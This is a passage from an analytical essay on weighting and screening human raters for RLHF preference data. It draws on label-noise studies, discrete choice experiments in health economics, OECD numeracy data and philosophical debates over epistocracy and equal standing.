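The discarded comparisons are probably the contested ones, and a model might improve because it no longer trains on them, even if nobody knows which raters are reliable. Removing unconfident judgments was meant to test this, but they made up only 4% of individual judgments. Removing them still produced about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. A fairer test would use unweighted votes and discard the 1,753 most evenly split of the 9,177 comparisons. If the model then did as well as with RGPO, the reliability scores would have contributed nothing.

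Chance could also explain much of the difference. With 500 questions, a win rate near 45% has a standard error of about 2 points, and Huang and colleagues list only one random seed for training. When they tried six values for the setting that controls how steeply the weight rises with agreement, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score varied between 36.1% and 39.1% with no clear trend. That spread is as large as the gain from RGPO. The best score came from the flattest weights, which ran only from 0.50 to 0.66.

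A reliability score may end up deciding between very similar responses. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asked for good ways to keep food warm. Four raters split evenly between two lists of tips, and RGPO ranked one above the other. Both lists suggest slow cookers, chafing dishes and insulated containers, so it is hard to see what a more competent rater would have noticed.

### A second method on the same raters

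Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, also estimated the reliability of MultiPref's 227 raters. Each rater has a number η, the probability that a given choice of theirs is right, much as in CrowdBT. But the language model being trained helps to decide which choices were right. Suppose the model currently gives B a 90% chance of being better, and a rater with η = 0.8 chooses A. The probability that this choice is right is then:

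(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

In ordinary training the choice would push the model strongly towards A. Here it pushes less than a quarter as hard and the rater's η also falls, so a rater counts as reliable to the extent that they agree with the model.

With DPO on MultiPref, this method raised Llama's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 36.7% to 41.1% and that of another small model, Mistral-7B, from 28.8% to 31.8%. These gains are somewhat larger than RGPO's. However, Cao and colleagues also tested the method on data that did not identify raters, treating all of it as one person's work. Mistral gained 7.0 points and Llama 3.3, so the method can help a great deal without distinguishing between raters. It may work mainly by discounting individual labels that look wrong.

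The result for Mistral also depended heavily on the starting value of η. With 0.9 the score rose by 7.0 points, but with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 it rose by only 2.4 to 2.9. Cao and colleagues used the best value in their main experiments, which probably makes the method look better than it would on a new problem.

### Experts and ordinary raters

MultiPref also allows a more direct comparison, because experts and ordinary raters judged the same answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. Some of these disagreements must be between a preference and a tie, since about a quarter of all MultiPref judgments are ties. Still, a graduate degree did not reliably lead the experts to the same judgment.

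To compare the groups without breaking ties, Jha used the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two ordinary raters. The groups gave different labels in 23.6% of these and chose opposite winners in 9.2%. These comparisons are probably easier than most, so the groups may differ more in the rest of the data. The differences did not change the ranking of the six language models that wrote the answers, although Jha estimates an 86% chance that they would change a ranking of ten models.

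This doesn't show which group was right. If an expert notices that a medical answer recommends a dangerous dose, an ordinary rater would presumably want to know, so the expert's choice is closer to what both would prefer on reflection. But if the expert likes technical detail and the ordinary rater doesn't, neither has made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* sorts the reasons for disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 into four classes: unclear tasks, response style, refusals, and errors. Competence would mainly help with errors. Jha did not train separate models on the two groups' choices, so we don't know whether the experts' labels would have produced a better model.

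### How much harm do wrong labels do?

Weighting raters can help only if unreliable ratings do real damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured that damage by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the pairs in Anthropic's public preference dataset, HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but the average difference between the scores of the better and worse answers shrank much faster. This difference halved at 16% swapped labels for a small reward model and at 33% for a larger one.

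In the Bradley-Terry model, randomly swapped labels can shrink the estimated reward gap between two responses without changing accuracy, which depends only on which response ranks higher. If response A beats response B in 73% of comparisons, the gap is 1. Swapping the labels in 10% of comparisons reduces A's win rate to 68% and the gap to 0.78. Swapping 30% reduces them to 59% and 0.37, but A still ranks first.

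A weaker training signal can make a reward model worse at choosing answers. Wu used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The picks improved less on a random choice as more labels were swapped, and didn't improve when half the labels were swapped. Yet each reward model's scores for its own picks kept rising as it chose from more answers, so a developer looking only at those scores would not have noticed the problem. The correlation between scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 to 0.39.

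The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score nearly eliminated the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Because Wu reversed every close pair, the errors resemble a mistake that all raters share more than carelessness. Raters who ignore how rare a disease is could have this kind of effect on questions about medical tests.

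Estimates of how many labels are wrong in real datasets vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the rate at 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP, which would make SHP's labels barely better than chance. Wu's 50 participants agreed with the HH-RLHF labels 56% of the time, which implies an error rate above 39%. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, compared the HH-RLHF labels with the preferences of eight reward models and found that in 26% of cases, at most three of the models agreed with the human label. All of these figures measure how often the labels disagree with some other standard, and only part of that disagreement is labeling error.

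### From cleaning labels to choosing a target

Yeh and colleagues made an early attempt to find and correct bad labels. In one example, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rater preferred an answer that suggested talking to the dog and letting it explain what it needed over one that recommended a bed and toys. All eight reward models scored the second answer higher. Three people then reviewed a sample of comparisons. Among the original labels that matched none of the reward models' scores and that the reviewers also rejected, they attributed 64% to plain mistakes. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama-3-8B trained on a cleaned version of the data won or tied 77% of its comparisons with the same model trained on the original data.

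Since then, careless human labels have lost much of their value. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human judgments can improve them further. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined relatively few careful human judgments with a very large number of AI labels. Raters had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. AI judges then labelled similar comparisons, using the human judgments as examples. The researchers kept 26 million of 40 million pairs, and their best reward model beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks. This result is not evidence for choosing raters by ability, because the raters' tools and instructions were part of the method.

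In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) weight training examples without judging which raters are reliable. They start with a small set of trusted comparisons and calculate how slightly increasing each training example's weight would change a reward model's performance on that set. They then adjust the weights, retrain the model and repeat.

The training data were 155,577 choices by users of Arena's public comparison site. The target was 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified people or automatic checks. Weighting reduced the reward model's prediction error on separate comparisons of this kind from 0.663 to 0.557. Always predicting 50-50 would score 0.693, so the unweighted model was only slightly better than chance. Weighting also restored most of the performance lost when the researchers mixed in ratings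 from suspected bots.

This method avoids the circularity of judging raters by their agreement with each other. It also tests the reward model on labels it has not seen, many of them from people, instead of asking an AI judge which model gives better answers. But a higher weight doesn't mean the rater was competent. A careful choice between two poems could get a low weight because it teaches the model nothing about science. Driss and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce subjective decisions about data quality, but whoever chooses the target still decides what counts as good data.

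### What the benchmarks leave out

Neither RGPO nor RE-PO has shown that it serves anyone's considered preferences better. In their benchmarks, an AI judge picks the better of two answers, and the people who supplied the ratings take no part in the judging. If a weighting method reduced the influence of raters who like warm answers, and the judge preferred plain ones, the score would rise even though those raters would like the model less.

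Changing the judge does not solve this, because different judges may share the same preferences. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref evaluation with an AI judge from another company and got similar results, which makes it less likely that the results reflected only one judge's preferences. But when Jha tested three open models as judges on MultiPref, all three agreed with the ordinary raters more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If other judges have the same tendency, a method that gave experts more influence could improve a model's answers but lower its score. The three judges also reversed their verdicts in 24 to 45% of comparisons when Jha swapped the order of the answers.

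Benchmarks for reward models have a related weakness. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that as scores on its first version rose from about 80 to over 90, performance on other benchmarks did not consistently improve. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used mathematical web pages and no human ratings to train reward models only to recognise which continuation belonged to a given passage. The version with the largest overall gain on the newer and harder RewardBench v2 improved by 7.7 points on average and by more than 5 on safety questions. If a reward model can improve this much without learning from anyone's choices, a similar gain from weighting raters is weak evidence that the model has learned more about what those raters want.

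In a more convincing test, researchers would train one model on weighted ratings and another on unweighted ratings, then ask the same raters to compare the two without knowing which was which, as Kirk and colleagues did with PRISM participants. They would need to include raters the method had given little weight. Giving the raters extra time and relevant facts, and planting a few errors, would bring their answers closer to considered preferences.

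### How companies choose raters

Developers have screened raters since the early days of RLHF, but for different qualities. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI selected people partly by how closely their judgments agreed with those of its own researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's approach in 2022. Anthropic chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreement, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. It did ban a few whose work was very poor. According to Wu, Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed on only 63% of comparisons.

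*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) hired experts in mathematics and 30 other subjects for $250 an hour through Surge AI, a company that recruits raters. At first, all three experts judging an answer agreed on whether it was correct only 61% of the time. This rose to 75% after the researchers told them to concentrate on major errors and omissions.

In September 2025 xAI laid off at least 500 of the people who helped train its chatbot, Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). The email to staff, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), said that xAI no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". The company announced a tenfold increase in specialist tutors, in fields such as medicine, finance and safety. It had reportedly tested its tutors shortly before the layoffs, but does not appear to have published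 any evidence that the scores predicted better ratings. The expansion may not have lasted, since *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that xAI later paused the hiring of specialists. Companies can also train raters as well as select them. An undated SpaceXAI advertisement, *Onboarding & Training Specialist*, describes a job that includes developing new tutors into top performers.

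A test of skill and a test of agreement can look the same to an applicant, who in both cases reads two answers and picks one. In the earlier example of an investment that falls by 50% and then rises by 50%, anyone can check which answer is right, so an applicant who fails has probably misunderstood the arithmetic. Suppose instead that two answers politely decline to take sides on abortion, one in a sentence and the other in three paragraphs. If the company's researchers prefer the short one, an applicant who picks the long one has only shown that their taste differs. A company that uses a single pass mark for both kinds of question cannot tell which applicants it rejected for lack of skill.

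## Whose values are lost when raters are screened?

Health economists have argued for about twenty years over whether to discard the answers of people who fail a test. One of their main tools, the discrete choice experiment, resembles rating work. A person sees two hypothetical treatments or services that differ in features such as cost, waiting time and side effects, and picks one. Researchers use a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model to estimate from many such choices how much people value each feature.

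Many researchers add questions to catch people who are not answering properly. In a dominance test, one option is at least as good as the other in every respect and better in some, so anyone who picks the worse option fails. In a repeat test, the same pair appears twice. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 112 experiments published in 2015 and found a dominance test in 28 of them. In 46% of those, the researchers excluded people for failing it, alone or in combination with other tests.

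### The case against deleting answers

Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, argued that deleting such responses can remove valid preferences, leave an unrepresentative sample and make the estimates less precise. Their claim was that researchers call too many answers irrational, not that every answer is rational. For example, some researchers had excluded people who always decided on a single feature. But someone who always picks the treatment with the lowest risk of death, whatever it costs, may care far more about survival than about money. Louviere and Lancsar (2009), in *Choice experiments in health*, repeat that such preferences are not irrational.

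Lancsar and Louviere also pointed to evidence that the standard model can accommodate such answers, since it already allows for some error. Tervonen and colleagues used each experiment's own estimates to calculate how many people the model predicted would fail each of 14 dominance tests. Fewer people failed than predicted in seven tests, more failed in two, and the difference was not significant in the other five. These predictions are not a strict standard, because a badly designed experiment gives weak estimates and therefore a high predicted failure rate (49% in one case).

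A single test is also a poor way to identify careless people. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people answer carefully and make a mistake 5% of the time, while the other 100 click at random between two answers. The test will remove 45 careful people and 50 careless ones, and the other 50 careless people will pass.

### Reasons for failing

In *Rationalising the 'irrational'* (2009), Ryan, Watson and Entwistle asked people to think aloud while they made their choices. The usual tests classed some participants as irrational even though their remarks suggested otherwise. Some had read more into the options than the researchers had written, assuming in particular that a more expensive medical test would be better. Healthcare Economist's *Think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009) quotes one participant as saying "pay cheap, pay dear". Another participant, who was unemployed, gradually stopped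 considering cost because they could not afford the £48 price. Screening out everyone who ignored cost would have excluded this person because they were poor.

I think the two cases call for different treatment. The unemployed participant understood the question and answered it. The participant who took price as a sign of quality reasoned sensibly, but might have chosen the cheaper test after learning that both were equally good. That makes the original choice poor evidence of the participant's considered preference. A clearer question would probably have fixed this without removing anyone.

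The reasons people give can also show that they chose by mistake. For *Is the value of a life or life-year saved context specific?* (2008), Mortimer and Segal posted a survey about public health programmes to Australian households and asked people to explain each choice briefly. Eight of the 274 respondents picked the worse programme in the dominance test. One of them chose the more expensive programme and wrote "costs less". Another chose the one that saved fewer lives and gave saving more lives as the reason. These people evidently wanted the same things as everyone else and had ticked the wrong box. Mortimer and Segal kept their answers because occasional lapses of attention were unlikely to bias the results.

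### Why exclusion often changes little

Removing people who fail these tests often makes little difference. Ten of the studies reviewed by Tervonen and colleagues compared results with and without them, and in all ten the estimates stayed much the same. Laba, Brien and Jan (2012), in *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, found the same among 161 Australians who chose between medicines. They kept everyone in their analysis, though only 91% passed a dominance test and 77% passed a repeat test. Excluding those who failed the dominance test did not change the estimates. Excluding those who failed the repeat test made the estimates less precise but did not change the relative importance of the features.

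Removing people changes an average by the share removed multiplied by the difference between those who stay and those who go. If 5% fail and their support for an option is 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's, removing them lowers overall support by only 1 point. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, for instance, between 3% and 8% of each group of students chose the worse option, so their answers could hardly have changed the results. The researchers kept these students because their choices might have followed a legitimate rule. The arithmetic explains much of the finding that exclusion is harmless, so that finding may not apply to stricter tests, such as a filter that discards half of all raters.

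A Swiss survey had a much higher failure rate. In *Task Shifting, eHealth and Shared Decision‐Making*, Föhn (2025) asked 4,745 adults to choose between ways of organising primary care. Each person made five choices and was then given the second one again. The 26% who changed their answer tended to have less education and lower health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information).

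People can fail this test without having answered carelessly. If everyone had an 85% chance of picking the option they liked better each time, 26% would still give two different answers. Föhn notes that learning or fatigue may also have played a part. The link with education suggests that some people were more consistent than others, although less educated people may also have found the two options in that pair harder to choose between.

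When Föhn's respondents imagined an acute health problem, their priorities also differed. The model put 64% of them in a group that cared most about having a doctor as the first point of contact, and the rest in a group that cared most about insurance premiums. Older and less educated people were more likely to be in the first group, so removing everyone who failed would probably have understated how much the public values seeing a doctor first.

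The change might have been small. For example, if 74% of those who failed and 61% of those who passed belonged to the larger group, removing those who failed would have reduced its share from 64% to 61%. Föhn found that the results for those who passed differed somewhat from the overall results, but not enough to change the conclusions much. Because the study was meant to inform policy and needed a representative sample, Föhn kept everyone who had failed the repeat test, but had already removed 358 people who finished the survey in less than half the median time, which is also a form of screening.

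In *Effects of financial incentives on motivating physical activity among older adults*, Farooqui, Tan and colleagues (2014) interviewed 1,000 Singaporeans aged 50 and over about walking programmes that differed in travel time, fees, rewards and sessions per week. They removed 19.8% of the sample for failing a single dominance test. The article does not compare the people they removed with those who stayed. If fewer sessions counted as better in the test, they could have removed people who enjoy walking.

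### Who would fail a numeracy test?

A numeracy test would not remove people evenly either. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports test results for people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The average numeracy score across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 263 out of 500, with a standard deviation of 58. A quarter of adults scored at the two lowest levels.

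| Groups compared | Gap in average numeracy |
|---|---|
| Men and women | 10 points |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and other graduates | 19 points |
| Native-born adults with native-born parents, and foreign-born adults with foreign-born parents | 38 points |
| Adults with a parent who has a degree or similar qualification, and adults whose parents did not finish upper secondary school | 49 points |
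| Adults with a degree or similar qualification, and adults who did not finish upper secondary school | under 61 points in Italy and Spain, over 102 in Germany and the United States |

In each row, the group named first scored higher. People aged 25 to 34 had the highest average scores, and people aged 55 to 65 had the lowest. The gap between native-born and foreign-born adults is largely due to other differences between them, but differences such as age and family background explain only a small part of the gap between education levels.

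The best income figures combine numeracy with literacy. According to the OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026), nearly one in three adults has low skills in at least one of the two. Those who work earn about five dollars an hour less than workers with medium skills, and the gap exceeds ten dollars in Singapore and Switzerland. Adults with low skills are also about a third less likely to be in the labour market.

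These gaps matter more when developers set a higher pass mark. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and scores in each group follow a bell curve. If the pass mark is the average score, women make up about 47% of those who pass. If only the top tenth pass, women make up 42%. The effect is much larger for a gap of 49 points between two groups of equal size. With the pass mark at the average, about 68% of the higher-scoring group and 32% of the lower-scoring group would pass. If only the top tenth pass, about 17% of the higher-scoring group and 3% of the lower-scoring group would.

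These calculations describe the general public. People who apply for rating work may be more alike, especially if they all have degrees. The short numeracy tests that developers might use also differ from the OECD's. Screening by degree instead of by test would exclude numerate people without degrees. The OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information processing skills among adults* recommends assessing skills directly instead of relying on qualifications.

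Attention checks also screen out some kinds of people more than others. A typical check hides an instruction in a long question, such as telling people to tick a particular answer regardless of their opinion. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances found in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?* (2014) that passing such checks was related to politically relevant characteristics. Results for those who pass may therefore not apply to everyone. Berinsky and his colleagues recommend using several checks instead of one, and reporting results at different levels of attention instead of discarding everyone who fails.

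### How screening can reverse a majority

Suppose that 1,000 raters compare two answers, A and B. Group X makes up 30% of the raters and group Y makes up 70%. In group X, 70% favour A, compared with 42% in group Y. Overall support for A is:

0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 42% = 50.4%

Now the developers introduce a test that half of group X and 90% of group Y pass. This leaves 150 raters from X and 630 from Y, so X's share falls from 30% to 19%. If those who pass have the same views as the rest of their group, support for A is now:

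(150 × 70% + 630 × 42%) / 780 = 47.4%

A majority for A has become a majority for B, although nobody has changed their mind.

The developers can correct this by weighting the remaining raters so that each group regains its original share. If each remaining rater from X counts as 2 and each from Y as 1.11, support for A returns to 50.4%.

This correction works only if, within each group, the raters who pass have the same views as those who fail. Suppose instead that half of group X passes, and that 65% of those who pass and 75% of those who fail favour A. Overall, 70% of the group still favours A, but the developers measure 65% because they hear only from those who pass.

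| Views within group X | All raters | After screening | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same among those who pass and fail | 50.4% | 47.4% | 50.4% |
| 65% for A among those who pass, 75% among those who fail | 50.4% | 46.4% | 48.9% |

In the second row, reweighting recovers only part of the loss, and B still wins. The developers no longer have ratings from the people who were screened out, so weighting the remaining raters by group cannot fully restore the missing views. Dividing X into smaller groups, for example by education, would help if those who pass and those who fail have similar views within each smaller group.

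The correction also becomes unreliable when very few people from a group pass. If only 5% of X passed, 15 raters would have to represent 300, so each would count as 20. The weighted result from the 645 remaining raters would be about as precise as a result from 148 equally weighted ones. Half of X pass the original test, so little precision is lost there, and the weighted result from 780 raters is about as precise as a result from 726 equally weighted ones.

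So far I have assumed that every vote reflects what the rater values. Suppose instead that raters are comparing the two earlier answers about the stroke drug, where A says the drug halves the risk, and that many people in group X misread A. On reflection, only 42% of group X would favour A, the same as in group Y, so overall support would be 42%. Suppose also that the test measures attention, not numeracy, so people in X who pass are as likely to misread A as those who fail. Screening then moves support for A from 50.4% to 47.4%, closer to the 42% who would favour it on reflection. Reweighting moves it back to 50.4% and restores the error.

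The votes are identical to those in the first row of the table. Whether the developers should reweight depends on why the groups disagree, which they cannot tell from the votes alone.

### Removed error or removed values?

Developers who screen AI raters face the same ambiguity. For example, keeping only the more consistent PluriHarms raters would raise the average harm rating, but it isn't clear whether this would remove mistakes or a more permissive view of harm. To find out, developers would need to keep the ratings of people who fail the screen and a code linking each rating to its rater. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so nobody could run this check on the published data.

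Random clicking pulls a group's support towards 50%, so it can't by itself explain the second row of the table, where support is further from 50% among those who fail (75%) than among those who pass (65%). The two groups must differ in their values, in a misunderstanding that members of one group share, or in how they react to something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers.

The strength of people's preferences is harder to compare because inconsistent choices can look like weak preferences in the usual estimates, as Louviere and Lancsar also warn. If raters who fail the screen seem to care half as much about both accuracy and warmth as those who pass, a lower β, meaning less consistent choices, could explain the whole difference. If they put warmth above accuracy while those who pass do the opposite, a uniformly lower β could not explain it, but the raters who fail might find accuracy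 harder to judge.

The most direct test is for developers to give raters who failed the screen more time and the relevant facts, then repeat the comparison. If support for A among those who failed in group X dropped from 75% to about 65%, most of the original difference probably came from misunderstanding. If support stayed near 75%, the difference more likely reflected values. Developers should also retest raters who passed, since they may have misread the answers too.

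For such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 75% on a single comparison, developers would need about 330 raters who passed screening and 330 who failed. Using many comparisons would reduce these numbers, provided that the same kind of difference appears in all of them. The explanation also has to be neutral. If it presents the drug's benefit only as a change from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, some raters may switch because the benefit now sounds trivial, so it should give both descriptions and state that they are equivalent.

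Comparing the effect of screening across different kinds of question would also help. Screening has probably removed errors if it changes the result only where an answer contains a misleading statistic. If it also changes the result for pairs of accurate answers that differ in warmth, it has probably removed some people's tastes. Asking raters for a one-line reason could distinguish a slip, such as writing "costs less" about the more expensive programme, from an assumption the developers had not considered.

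Some raters who fail screening should be helped instead of removed. Veldwijk (2016) concluded from think-aloud interviews that participants could complete a discrete choice experiment, but that researchers may need to take extra steps, depending on participants' age, education and health literacy, to make sure they understand it. If a rater gives sound answers after a short explanation of percentages, keeping them in the pool also preserves any values that are more common among people like them.

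### Choosing the raters openly

Screening raters decides whose views count, even if no one states that choice. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that makes the choice explicit. It addresses tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where groups of people disagree about the right label and the usual majority vote overrides the minority.

The system built by Gordon and colleagues learns to predict how each rater would judge an item, even one that the rater never saw. A developer then chooses which groups should sit on a jury and in what proportions. The system fills the seats with raters from those groups, predicts each one's judgment and combines the results. A developer could, for example, give more seats to women and Black people, who are common targets of online abuse. When the researchers asked practitioners to compose juries, the practitioners chose diverse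 ones, which changed 14% of the classifications.

In the earlier example, the developers could reserve 30% of the seats for group X, then check how the outcome changes if they reserve 19% instead. They would have to choose a figure, and they could publish it so that other people could object. Whether a group's share should ever depend on its members' competence is a separate question of fairness.

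A jury can represent only people whose ratings are in the data. If the developers remove everyone who fails a test before training the system, it will fill group X's seats with predictions for only the members who passed, and support for A will be too low for the same reason as after reweighting. Like NUTMEG, the system cannot distinguish a group's values from a misunderstanding its members share.

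## Should more competent raters count for more?

Political philosophers have long argued over whether people who know more should have more say, an arrangement they call epistocracy. Most of their arguments are about elections, so they need some adjustment to apply to paid raters.

### The case for unequal weight

The best-known proposal is John Stuart Mill's, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), to give educated people extra votes. Mill accepted that everyone with a stake in a decision should have a voice, but denied that all voices should be equal. If two people share a business and disagree, one has to give way, and Mill thought it less unjust for that to be the person with worse judgment. In a national vote nobody has to give way completely, because every opinion can count for something and better-informed opinions can count for more.

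Mill also required that anyone, however poor, be able to earn extra votes by passing an open examination, and that the extra votes never let the educated outweigh everyone else. The second limit conflicts with log-odds weights, which work best when there is a right answer. Suppose 30% of raters pick the better answer 90% of the time and the others 60% of the time. Log-odds weights would count each rater in the first group 5.4 times as much as each rater in the second, giving the first group 70% of the total influence. Under Mill's limit, each could count at most 2.3 times as much.

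Mill applied his argument for giving wiser people more say only to shared concerns. In a matter that affects one person alone, that person may follow their own opinion, however much wiser someone else may be. A reward model that shapes answers for millions of people is a shared concern. But greater competence doesn't entitle anyone to decide how chatty another user's own assistant should be, because that affects only that user.

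In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Jason Brennan (2011) starts instead from the harm that incompetent decisions do to other people. He imagines a jury that ignores the trial and convicts the defendant, and argues that the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict, even if it is correct. Brennan concludes that when people impose important decisions on others by force, they must be competent and must decide competently. He therefore thinks that citizens should have to show some competence before voting, perhaps by passing an exam.

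This principle applies poorly to most chatbots, since nobody forces users to accept an answer. It fits better where a government uses an AI system to decide who receives a benefit. The principle also applies to each decision separately, so a good record does not make up for a careless decision. A rater with an excellent record who misreads one percentage would fail Brennan's standard on that comparison, but a weight based on past accuracy would still count the mistaken choice heavily.

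A third argument, closer to the purpose of RLHF, is that counting people's mistakes equally doesn't benefit them. In the earlier example of a test for a rare disease, 60% of raters preferred the answer with the wrong statistic. If they would reject that answer on reflection, a reward model that follows the other 40% serves them better than one that follows their own choices. Everyone's considered preferences still count equally, and the weights reflect only how much each choice reveals about those preferences. *Epistocracy and Public Interests* lists Brennan's similar proposal to work out how people would have voted with the relevant information and let that override the actual result.

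The argument assumes that competent raters want what the others would want on reflection. Someone also has to decide which choices are mistakes. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether developers could abuse such corrections to remove inconvenient feedback.

### Who made the expert boss?

According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), the philosopher David Estlund rejects the epistocrats' inference that knowing more entitles someone to power, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. Brennan illustrates it with a nutritionist, who may know which diet would be best for someone but has no right to impose it. Many democrats reply to epistocrats that political questions have no right answers, or that knowledge of the answers is evenly spread, but Estlund finds neither reply conclusive.

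Brennan answers that an exam does not make anyone boss, because it only keeps power from the incompetent. In practice the difference is small, because removing half of the raters doubles the influence of each one who remains.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* provides a better answer by distinguishing evidence from authority. Developers can consult raters for evidence because of what they know, or give them authority because of who they are, for example as members of a representative sample. A developer who relies on a pharmacist's evidence about a dose does not give the pharmacist the right to decide how cautious the chatbot should be. Estlund's objection is therefore weak when raters help to establish a fact, and much stronger when they decide a question that no fact can settle.

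*Authority and Expertise* adds that an expert's authority is justified only if it makes up for people's own unreliability and obeying the expert does not expose them to very similar problems. Users who cannot judge a statistic may be equally unable to judge who is good at statistics, so they need some other reason to trust the developers' choice of experts.

Elections can justify giving some raters more power than others, because elected raters get their authority from the users. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-functioning representative democracy already gives competent people more power, while avoiding the usual objections to epistocracy. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the people an AI system affects could elect representatives to give feedback, or delegate their right to give it.

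### What else comes with competence?

Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), accepts that a good education helps people govern wisely, other things being equal, but adds that educated people may also share biases that cancel out the benefit. He considers this one of the best reasons for rejecting the literacy tests that Southern US states once used to keep poor Black people from voting.

One could try to remove the bias by choosing educated people who match the whole population in race, class and gender. Estlund replies that they might still have a bias that nobody can measure or has thought of. He holds that a system of government must be justifiable to everyone whose objections are reasonable. He considers this suspicion reasonable, so he does not have to show that such a bias exists.

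This demanding standard also counts against giving disadvantaged groups more say because of their special insight. Estlund rejects the argument that victims of injustice know best what justice requires, since one can reasonably suspect that their experience has also distorted their judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by contrast, relies on the idea that often only people in the right position can foresee how a decision will harm them. A developer who accepted Estlund's standard could still give women more seats on a jury that judges abusive comments, but would have to justify this on grounds of fairness instead of insight.

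In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), Ingham and Wiens put the objection in statistical terms. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may still be at higher risk than people who don't, because they were at higher risk to begin with. In the same way, knowledge might improve everyone's judgment even if knowledgeable people, as a group, judge worse than others. For example, some voters may be well informed because they are committed partisans, and their partisanship may worsen their judgment more than their knowledge improves it.

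The same could happen with raters. Suppose they have to pick the explanation that most patients would find clearer, and numeracy makes a rater 10 percentage points more accurate. If numerate people also tend to like technical prose, they might be right only 60% of the time, up from 50% without their numeracy, while less numerate raters are right 65% of the time. Giving numerate raters more weight would then make the results worse, even though numeracy made each of them more accurate.

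According to Ingham and Wiens, Brennan replies that people mostly do not vote in their own interest, so an educated electorate would not simply favour itself. They answer that selfishness is only one of many possible sources of bias. But their argument relies on nobody being able to measure directly who votes correctly, and for some questions developers can measure which raters choose correctly. If numerate raters notice more planted errors, that result already includes the effect of any hidden bias on comparisons of that kind. No such check exists for tone or political neutrality, so the objection still applies there. It shows that there is no good reason to expect unequal weights to be an improvement, though Ingham and Wiens acknowledge that it does not show equal weights are better.

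### Equal standing

Some people would object to unequal weights even if competent raters did judge better, because they believe that each person is entitled to an equal say and that counting someone's view for less treats that person as an inferior. Social choice theorists, who study mathematically how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, express this as a condition called anonymity. It requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots, so any rule that gives some voters more weight violates it.

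*The Limits of Tolerance* (2025) considers anonymity, meaning that everyone's judgment counts equally, important for judging community standards, but says it may be undesirable for a panel that includes both a Nobel laureate and a graduate student. Conitzer and colleagues raise the possibility that it is also undesirable for people who rate AI outputs, some of whom are more experienced than others, and leave open whether democratic norms apply to these raters.

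Mill thought that people rightly feel insulted when they have no voice, but that only a fool takes offence when someone who understands a subject better has more influence over it. His view is plausible within a single subject, but less so if a rater's low weight for medical statistics also applies to poetry.

Anonymity is also a weak guarantee. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that an AI system satisfies it if it ignores everyone equally. They also doubt that it suits AI, because some people have more at stake than others. For instance, a chatbot's advice about epilepsy drugs affects someone with epilepsy more than it affects a healthy person. This is a reason for unequal weights that is unrelated to competence, and weighting people by their stake would conflict with weighting them by competence if the people most affected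 are less numerate than average.

The best reply to the demand for equal standing is that the demand applies to people rather than to their clicks, and a click can misrepresent the person who made it. If a rater chose an answer because she misread it, giving her choice full weight does not respect her view. But a rater who likes warm answers has made no mistake, and giving his choice less weight means caring less about what people like him want.

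### How rating differs from voting

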